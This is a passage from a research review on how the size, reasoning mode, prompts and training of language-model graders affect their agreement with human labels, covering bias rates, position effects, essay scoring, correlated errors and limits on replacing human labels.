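The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one set to write out its reasoning and a verdict, as a prompted grader does, and another as preference models. Accuracy rose with size in both sets. The bias rate fell noticeably with size among the models that wrote verdicts, but stayed low and roughly flat among the preference models.

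The flat curve may not hold for preference models in general, because both sets of models had been trained on examples of these same biases. At 7 billion parameters, this training cut the preference model's bias rate from 30.4% to 12.2%. The verdict-writing model's rate at that size was 26.9% before any training, 20.7% after training without the bias examples and 10.8% with them. If training had already removed most of the bias at every size, increasing size could reduce it little further. The size curve therefore describes trained graders, and an untrained prompted grader might behave differently.

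The bias rate also counts only verdicts that change from correct to wrong. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a prompted grader, 384 correct verdicts became wrong after the cue, but 291 wrong ones became correct. Its bias rate was 10.2%, while its accuracy fell by only about two points. If larger graders change their verdicts less often, their bias rate will fall even if the cues pull them just as strongly in one direction.

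Measuring accuracy also cannot replace testing for bias. Two preference models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 each judged 83% of the original pairs correctly, but their bias rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to that model's larger and better-filtered training data.

### Position bias and order sensitivity in an image grader

A grader can stop favoring a position and still give verdicts that depend on the order. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found this in models that choose the best of three or four generated images. The models were Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each saw the images for 300 prompts in three different orders, and Seo compared its choices with human ratings from 0 to 1:

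| Measure | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the first image (27.8% expected by chance) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Prompts on which the choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Average rating of chosen image, above random choice | 0.039 | 0.097 |

Seo ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision to fit it in memory. At that precision, the smaller model chose the first image 48.2% of the time, almost as often as it did without the reduction, so precision does not explain the difference.

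The first two rows can differ because position bias is only one way that order can affect verdicts. A grader might favor the first image on some prompts and the last on others, so that it favors neither position overall but order still decides many of its choices. Yang and colleagues reported the share of verdicts that change after a swap, which combines both effects. A grader that still changes 14.7% of its verdicts may therefore have no overall preference for either position.

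The difference matters to a developer who discards any verdict that changes with the order. On prompts where the 4-billion-parameter model's choice changed, its picks were 0.030 worse than random. The 8-billion-parameter model's picks on such prompts were still 0.068 better than random, so the same filter would have discarded useful choices. Seo added the larger model after the main experiment and describes the size comparison as exploratory.

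### Size within families and across them

Comparisons that mix families often make size look unimportant. Han and colleagues had 54 models mark 1,994 answers against reference answers, and concluded that size "isn't the determining factor". Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, agreed with people more closely than OpenAI's GPT-4o did (kappa 0.774 against 0.728). But these models also differ in data, training and design. Comparing models within a family gives a different impression:

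| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |

In each family, the graders' agreement with people, measured by kappa, rose substantially from the smallest model to the largest. Llama 3.1 stopped improving once it roughly matched the average kappa between two people, 0.801. Size seems to have mattered a good deal up to that level of agreement.

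Model family mattered about as much as size. At nearly the same size, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.20 ahead of Qwen2.5 7B, close to Qwen2.5's gain from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The gains with size in these three families make it less likely that larger graders are generally worse at this task, even though the 200-answer sample had suggested they were for Qwen3.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, provide two more comparisons within families. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and people labeled each pair on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, with ties allowed. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as an error:

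| Grader | Readable verdicts | Accuracy | Accuracy when readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2% | 31.7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% | 46.2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 27.8% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.9% | 55.5% | 57% |

The last column divides accuracy by the share of readable verdicts. On this rough measure, about a third of the larger models' lead came from giving readable verdicts more often. Always answering "tie" would be right 47.7% of the time on this benchmark, so macro-F1, which gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, is a better guide than accuracy. The larger models also led on macro-F1, by 38.6 to 25.8 for Qwen2.5 and by 40.7 to 24.2 for Llama 3.1. But the newer Qwen3 32B, with less than half the parameters of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 46.5.

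Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, come closest to recommending a minimum size. They tested 37 models with five prompts, mostly on detecting harmful or otherwise unwanted output. They favor GPT-4o, open models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones, such as Qwen2.5 14B.

This cut-off is approximate because the study mixes model families and a single annotator labeled its 534 items. In the first round, models with up to 9 billion parameters also needed an F1 score of only 0.85 to pass, while larger ones needed more than 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the grader flags.) Because the pass marks differed, Gemma 2 passing at 9 billion parameters and failing at 27 billion does not show that the smaller version was better.

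When Biskupski and Kleber repeated each judgment five times, some smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. But every grader they tested this way was at least 95% consistent.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, which makes it possible to compare the effects of reasoning and size. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on RewardBench, and showed every pair in both orders. These are the accuracies on three of its four parts:

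| Model | Hard chat: direct | Hard chat: reasoning | Math and code: direct | Math and code: reasoning | Safety: direct | Safety: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 44.5% | 46.6% | 51.5% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| 1.7B | 46.6% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 86.9% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| 4B | 60.1% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.1% | 84.2% | 87.7% |

On hard chat, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched the 4-billion-parameter model without it. On mathematics and code, it scored ten points higher. Reasoning multiplied the smaller model's computation on hard chat by 1.6, while moving to the larger model would multiply it by about 2.4 if computation is proportional to the number of parameters. On safety, reasoning barely helped the smaller model, and the larger model scored 13 points higher.

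RewardBench's hard chat part consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, so these results can be compared with those of Yang and colleagues. The direct scores of 46.6% and 60.1% are close to their 46.3% and 61.7% for the same two models. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 78.8%, well above the 67.8% they found for a 32-billion-parameter model. The prompts and a few of the items differ, but reasoning seems to have helped a small grader more on this kind of task than an eightfold increase in size did.

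Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model less sensitive to irrelevant features. With reasoning, 91.3% of its verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the answers, up from 83.4% without it. When they made the worse answer longer, 83.5% stayed the same, up from 73.9%.

With reasoning switched on, the smallest model still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety. Jayarao and colleagues infer from this that a grader needs a minimum capacity. But reasoning raised the same model's accuracy on mathematics and code by 19 points, so any minimum depends on the task.

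Asking a grader for a written justification has less effect than switching on a trained reasoning mode. In the seven-language benchmark, Mikhailov and colleagues found that requesting a rationale did not consistently bring graders closer to human preferences. Graders often justified verdicts that people disagreed with.

### Rubrics, prompts and rating scales

A rubric improved safety grading where reasoning could not, except in the smallest model. Jayarao and colleagues added a checklist that defined, for example, what a proper refusal contains and when a refusal is excessive. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 84.5%, about level with the 4-billion-parameter model without a rubric, for 24% more computation. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 84.2% to 95.3%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 47.8% to 44.0%, perhaps because it could not apply the checklist.

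Biskupski and Kleber similarly found that more elaborate prompts mainly helped Qwen2.5 14B and models with at least 32 billion parameters, while smaller models usually did better with simpler prompts. Giving every model the same elaborate prompt may therefore overstate the advantage of large graders, and giving them all a minimal prompt may understate it. More instructions do not always help large models, however. When the researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, to review and correct their own verdicts, performance fell for almost every combination of model and prompt.

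*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared design choices such as prompt detail and rating scale across ten recent reasoning models. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and judged whether 600 answers to very difficult questions were correct, with the right answer in the prompt. More detailed prompts made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. For toxicity, which is more subjective, they reduced the average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Changing only the rating scale shifted a grader's average rating by up to 0.93 points.

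On the 600 answers, the graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, and reducing their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. This is consistent with the gains from reasoning in the small Qwen3 models, because here every model still reasoned, and comparing an answer with the correct one is easier than judging it unaided. Whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on a verdict, that verdict became the label used to measure accuracy, so the accuracy figure cannot reveal mistakes that most graders share.

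Leniency, the share of a grader's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, varied far more than accuracy. Changing the model shifted it by up to 56 percentage points, and detailed prompts lowered it by 29. A grader with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on 600 answers, so a few verdicts can change this share considerably. In both tasks, the choice of model made more difference than the prompt, the scale or the reasoning effort. But the ten models come from seven developers, so the study cannot show how much of that difference is due to size.

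## Which human labels a larger grader comes to match

A grader's measured agreement with people depends on which people researchers asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the same graders with two groups of raters. Agreement increased with model size for only one of the groups.

### One set of summaries, two groups of raters

The material came from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 summarizing systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had six Qwen2.5 models score the same summaries and calculated the correlation between each model's scores and each group's average rating. The table shows the mean over the four qualities:

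| Parameters | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |

A 64-fold increase in model size appears not to improve the grading of summaries when the scores are compared only with the crowdworkers' ratings. Comparing the same scores with the experts' ratings shows a large gain, about two thirds of it between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

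The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion one on coherence, fluency and relevance. Rounding cannot explain the dip, because each score was an average of five digits weighted by the model's probabilities. Nor can unreadable replies, because the models always put at least 99.97% of their probability on those digits. Narayanan suspects that the model was sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but tested only one wording. There was only one model of each size, so the dip could also be an accident of that model's training.

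### What the crowdworkers' ratings measured

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so random rating does not explain the near-zero correlations. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The graders' lack of skill does not explain the result either. The experts' average ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality, and the largest grader's ratings did so at 0.025 to 0.073. A grader that reproduced the experts' averages exactly would therefore have appeared to fail when tested against the crowdworkers' ratings.

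SummEval had already reported that crowdworkers' and experts' ratings were unrelated. It also noted that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar ratings on all four qualities, as if rating a general impression. Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.068 between this impression and the experts' overall view. Summary length also explained little, with a correlation of at most 0.087 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

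A more informative check splits up the variance of the ratings. The share that comes from differences between systems is

η² = Σ n(s) × (mean for system s − overall mean)² / Σ (rating − overall mean)²

where n(s) is the number of summaries from system s. The top sum runs over systems and the bottom one over all summaries. If every system had the same average rating, η² would be 0. Ratings unrelated to the systems would still give about 0.009 by chance. The same calculation with articles in place of systems has a chance level of about 0.062, because there are more articles than systems. These are the ranges over the four qualities:

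| Source of ratings | Share from systems | Share from articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.109–0.155 |
| Experts | 0.179–0.339 | 0.054–0.232 |
| 32-billion-parameter grader | 0.323–0.449 | 0.128–0.178 |

The crowdworkers rated summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, but they did not consistently prefer any system. Their ratings are therefore of little use for comparing systems, which is what SummEval is for. They may have been responding to the articles themselves, though Narayanan did not identify the cause.

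The graders' average share from systems rose from 0.055 at the smallest size to 0.395 at the largest, above the experts' 0.265. A bias toward particular systems would also raise the share, so this does not prove that the largest grader separates good systems from bad ones better than experts do. Length could cause such a bias, since the systems differ in how much they write and the grader's scores vary with length. Removing the effect of length lowered the share only to 0.369.

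The study does not show that crowdworkers are worse raters than experts. Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. In other work the two kinds of rater agree well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had an expert relabel 120 items, and the expert agreed with the majority of crowdworkers on 88.3% of them.

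Narayanan also tested only one dataset, one model family and one prompt, which described the four qualities in different words from the raters' instructions. Other datasets would be hard to find, because of the 13 collections Narayanan examined, only SummEval had separate ratings from two groups in enough detail to repeat the comparison summary by summary.

### Consistent labels and valid labels

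In measurement theory, labels are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure the intended quality. Labels can be reliable without being valid. If five teachers all marked essays by neatness of handwriting, their average mark would be very consistent but would not measure the quality of the argument.

Reliability limits how high a grader's correlation can go. Suppose that each label is a true rating plus random error, and let R be the share of the labels' variance that comes from the true ratings. A grader that always returned the true rating would then have a correlation with the labels of

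highest expected correlation = √R

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a way to estimate this ceiling when some items have noisier ratings than others. Averaging the ratings of k people raises it, because their errors partly cancel out:

R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

For coherence, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.56 and a single crowdworker's 0.49. Averaging three experts' ratings raises reliability to 0.79, and averaging five crowdworkers' raises it to 0.83, so the ceilings on a grader's correlation with these averages are 0.89 and 0.91. The largest grader's correlations were 0.57 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers. Researchers often correct for noise by dividing a correlation by its ceiling, but the corrected values here are 0.64 and 0.03. The gap remains, and the correction doesn't show that the two groups were rating different things.

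The ceiling can also be too high, because the formulas assume that raters make independent errors. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in their second round, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting mistakes, and some may come from experts adopting one another's errors.

### Reading a flat curve

A simple model separates the possible causes of a flat curve. Let a be the correlation between the grader's scores and the intended quality, and v the correlation between the labels' true ratings and that quality. If the grader and the labels have nothing else in common,

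observed correlation = a × v × √R

Here are three invented sets of labels and a grader that improves with size:

| Labels | Small grader, a = 0.3 | Medium grader, a = 0.6 | Large grader, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent (v = 1, R = 0.83) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Valid but noisy (v = 1, R = 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Consistent but not valid (v = 0.05, R = 0.83) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

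Random errors in the human labels shrink the measured gain from a larger grader, but agreement still rises with scale, so a test with enough items will still detect the gain. If the labels record something other than what the grader is meant to judge, they hide the gain almost completely, even when they are consistent.

A flat curve therefore shows that a grader's agreement with one set of labels has stopped changing, which does not by itself mean that the grader has stopped improving. If the curve is flat near the ceiling, agreement has little room to rise. If it is flat well below the ceiling, the next step is to check how well other qualified people predict the same labels. If they do much better than every grader, the graders or their prompts are probably at fault. If they do equally badly, as SummEval's experts did, the labels are more likely the problem. The flat curves on WorldPM's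 subjective tests could have either cause, or they could reflect raters' taste in style.

### Essay marks in the right order but at the wrong level

For essays, how high the marks are matters as well as their order. Researchers usually measure agreement on marks with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts a disagreement of two levels four times as much as a disagreement of one.

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive commercial models mark 258 essays by pupils learning English. The models gave marks from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, and two trained people had marked each essay on the same traits:

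| Grader | Mean QWK over six traits | Average difference from human mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.13 | −1.28 levels |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | −1.16 levels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.29 | −0.77 levels |
| One human rater against the other | 0.50 | – |

About 0.23 of each difference arises because the researchers rounded half marks up when they averaged the two people's marks, and the rest arises because the graders marked more severely than the people did. The graders still put the essays in roughly the right order, and their marks correlated with the essays' overall scores at 0.62 to 0.72. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised all of Gemini's marks by one level, its share of exact matches doubled from 29.8% to 59.6%, which is higher than the 51.4% exact agreement between the two people. They chose this shift after seeing the results, so it shows what caused the errors rather than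 how much agreement a user could expect.

They suspect that the human raters had learned in training to judge the essays against those of other English learners. If so, a larger grader given the same written descriptions of the levels would still lack this information, because the descriptions did not mention it. The higher-priced models were not reliably better than the same company's cheaper model. On these essays, two of the three had exact-match rates 6 to 8 percentage points higher, and the third had a rate 2 points lower. These pairs do not isolate size, since two of the higher-priced models were also older than their cheaper counterparts.

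One fine-tuned model, Perplexity's Decider, did not have this problem. It has 27 billion parameters and returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. It matched the human mark 51.0% of the time, about as often as the two people matched each other. Nothing in its published list of training data explains this result.

Severity also varies widely among graders that seem equally good. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. With a pass mark of 600, one severe grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its marks with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, although it then wrongly passed 16%. Averaging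 several marks by the same grader for each essay made the graders more consistent but not more accurate.

Low agreement can have causes other than severity. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.203 for grammar, where the grader was about one level too severe. For content in another set of essays, QWK was only 0.391 even though the average mark was nearly right. Adding a constant to every mark would improve agreement in the grammar case but not in the content case.

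The most direct evidence on size comes from *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), which tested 18 open models, with 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 essays by American pupils. Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, compared with 0.745 between human raters. It correlated only weakly with model size (rank correlation 0.37, which could be chance). Within model families, most gains came at the smaller sizes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 rose from 0.28 at 30 billion parameters to 0.44 at 120 billion and 0.49 at 550 billion, but DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.47 at both 284 billion and 1.6 trillion.

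The human marks had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with typically 0.42 for the graders' marks. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert word counts into marks, and length alone reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any of the 18 models. A grader could therefore agree better with these raters just by rewarding length. Longer essays may be better, or the raters may have given length too much weight, and we can't tell which from the marks. Combining length with the marks of the three best models raised the QWK to 0.758, so the models' marks added information that length alone did not provide.

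The strongest commercial models may already grade essays as people do. On the 50 essays that Rangel and Davalos gave to every model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without adjustment. With so few essays, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Emotional support, where people agree less

People agree even less about whether a reply is comforting. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) used language models to grade 49 chatbots on emotional support. It compared chatbots of different sizes, not graders of different sizes. Among 15 Qwen chatbots, quality correlated more strongly with model generation (rank correlation 0.80) than with parameter count (0.57), and the gains from size leveled off within a generation.

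They registered their hypotheses in advance and promised to report failures as well as successes. In one check, they predicted how their scoring would rank models built to behave in known ways, and 13 of 16 predictions held. They also withdrew an earlier claim, based on comparing different models, that reasoning makes chatbots worse at emotional support. When they switched reasoning on and off in the same 11 models, it made none of them significantly worse.

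Their graders agreed with one another much more than with people. On 74 real support conversations, the main grader's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three graders from other model families. The graders' combined scores correlated at only about 0.40 with participants' ratings, and a measure that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15.

Huang and colleagues treat the typical correlation between two human raters, about 0.45, as a ceiling. If that figure is the reliability of a single rater, however, a perfect grader could reach √0.45, or about 0.67. Their graders could therefore have considerable room to improve. High agreement among the graders does not rule this out, because they may make the same mistakes.

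When Huang and colleagues rewrote their rubric so that graders counted specific features of a reply, the spread between strong graders' scores fell by 85%, while the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 barely changed. A more capable grader may therefore apply such a rubric more consistently, but people still have to decide whether those features are what make a reply comforting.

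## Grading work at or above the grader's own level

A grader can improve without grading new work more accurately, because the models it grades improve too. Suppose that three successive graders judge 70%, 80% and 88% of a fixed set of answers correctly, and that the answers come from chatbots of the first grader's time. If each generation of chatbots makes subtler mistakes than the last, the same graders might score 70%, 71% and 69% on answers from chatbots of their own time. The fixed test would show steady improvement, but a developer who always used the newest grader on the newest chatbots would see none. Song and colleagues' results suggest this can happen, since checking helped less when a stronger model had written the answers.

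### Graders trained on older models' answers

Fine-tuned graders may be especially exposed to this problem because they learn from particular models' answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated the passage of time by comparing two groups of models on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker group, made up of older or smaller models, solved about 25% of the problems on a single attempt, and the stronger group, made up of newer or larger models, solved about 45%. The researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model and trained graders to pick the right one. They used three training methods and three base models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. They trained some graders only on the weaker group's answers and others only on the stronger group's.

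Graders trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, and training on newer answers instead improved accuracy on newer answers. Both results held for all nine combinations of base model and method.

Graders seem to do best on the kind of answer they trained on. Graders trained on newer answers generally did worse on older ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the results, though newer answers might be harder to judge. The loss was smaller than when graders trained on older answers judged newer ones, and graders trained on newer answers judged older ones about as well as graders trained on older answers did. Training on older answers first and newer ones afterward gave the most balanced results.

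Graders built on larger base models did not reliably lose less accuracy. When Singh and colleagues trained graders only to imitate correct judgments, the 24-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the two smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold across the other methods. They recommend testing each grader separately.

All the graders were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to training questions, possibly because they had memorized solutions during training. A test that reuses training questions could therefore overstate how accurate a grader will be in use, even if every answer in the test is new.

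### Mistakes that graders share with other models

A grader can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of different models overlap. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement on a set of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option, add up the products over all options, and then average over questions. E is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options,

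E = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

For example, suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and are fully confident in every answer. Then E is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they choose the same option on 76% of questions, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

The researchers then had nine graders mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The graders had no reference answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

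More accurate models tend to be more similar to a strong grader, so Goel and colleagues also calculated the correlation between similarity and the grader's marks that remained after controlling for accuracy. It was positive for all nine graders. These are the values for the three families with more than one size:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.60 | 32B: 0.43 | 72B: 0.42 |
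| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.65 | – | 70B: 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.65 | – | 27B: 0.65 |

Larger graders seem to favor similar models somewhat less, at least in two of the families. But each correlation is based on 39 models, so a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.77, and the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

A grader can favor a chatbot just because the two make the same mistakes, even if it has no preference for familiar answers. Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader accepts all of those answers. It also accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake itself. If it shares 15 mistakes with the first chatbot and 5 with the second, it will score the first at 75% and the second at 65%, although they are equally accurate. Using a grader from another company removes this advantage only if the two companies'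 models make different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also report that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. This would make larger graders worse at catching other strong models' errors than their accuracy suggests. It would also limit how much a jury of several strong models can improve on a single grader, and the juries that Yang and colleagues tested did gain less than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

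Some of the rise might come from the questions rather than the models. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Two perfect models would both score 90%, agree on every question and have a CAPA of 1. As models improve, flawed and very hard questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which can raise measured similarity even if the models were trained quite differently.

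When a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels, differences between the two can help. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes overlapped less with the weaker model's. Labels from a small grader may therefore still improve a larger model, if the grader has learned information that the larger model lacks.

### How many human labels a grader can save

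A grader that is not clearly better than the newest models can rank them in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove an extreme case in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and marks answers by whether they match its own. A model that corrects half of the grader's mistakes and matches it elsewhere is right 90% of the time and scores 90%. A perfect model scores only 80%, because the grader counts every correction as an error. The ranking is exactly reversed if all the models under test are right wherever the grader is right.

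A common remedy is to collect a few human labels and use them to correct the grader's marks. Let h be 1 if the human label says that an answer is right, and g be 1 if the grader accepts the answer. The developer has g for a very large number of answers and h for only n of them. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

estimate = w × (average g on unlabeled answers) + average of (h − w × g) on labeled answers

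The second part cancels the grader's bias, whatever it is. The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the grader, and with the best weight, the corrected estimate is never worse than one from the human labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues reach their limit in three steps:

1. They show that n human labels plus unlimited grader marks are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) human labels, where ρ is the correlation between h and g.
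2. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better, provided that it uses only the scores and not the content of the questions.
3. They prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Together these imply that the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. It can therefore replace no more than half of them, however many answers it marks.

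To illustrate the third step, suppose that a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and that the grader also makes 200 mistakes. The most useful such grader would reject all 200 wrong answers and, by mistake, 200 right ones, so only half of its rejections would be correct. Here ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. In general, if the model and the grader each have accuracy b, the best possible factor is 2b, which approaches 2 only as b approaches 1.

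The factor can be much lower, depending on which mistakes the grader makes. These invented graders all mark a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Agreement with human labels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 87.5% | 50% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.7 |

With 500 human labels and no grader, the 95% margin of error on this model's accuracy is about 3.5 points. The first grader would reduce it to 2.8 points, the same margin that 800 human labels would give without a grader. The second grader agrees with people as often as the first does, but it would barely change the margin.

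A grader can agree closely with human labels without reducing the number of labels a developer needs. If a model is right 90% of the time, a program that accepts 90% of the model's answers at random agrees with the human labels 82% of the time, and its average mark is exactly right. But its marks contain no information about the model, so the developer would need as many human labels as before to find out that the average happened to be right.

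Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, with ε no greater than 1, this correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. The third LLM grader in the table makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, so its limit is 8, and it reaches 3.7. If a larger grader and a newer model both halve their mistakes, ε and the limit stay the same. A developer who upgrades both at the same pace should therefore not expect to need a smaller share of human labels.

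In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the savings mostly stayed below a factor of two, the theoretical limit for equally accurate graders, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it marked. On MMLU, the savings from three graders exceeded this limit only when strong graders marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the savings from GPT-4 stayed below two for all six chatbots. Using a grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, this raised the factor slightly above two for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but not for models at or near the grader's own level.

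The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than doing the work, as it can be when the grader has a reference solution, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized grader that is more accurate than the models it grades. Choosing which answers to label, rather than sampling them at random, might also help a little, although the researchers found that it rarely took the saving past a factor of two for the strongest models. The proof covers only unbiased estimates, so a developer who can tolerate some bias may need fewer labels. The limit also applies to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model.

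### Choosing between research proposals

Some work has no answer key, and only experts can label it. Proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, are an example. Developers would like graders to judge these proposals because they hope to automate part of the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers.

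Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident.

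The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The 77% is an estimate because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The models scored from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Other researchers predicted the labels much better than any model did, so the labels were not just noise.

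With 92 pairs, the 95% margin on a score of 60% is ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is wider because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. The researchers tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be about one in two. Fable 5's 17-point gap to the human estimate is less likely to be luck, because the margin on it is about 13 points if the pairs are treated as independent.

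Two further results suggest Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

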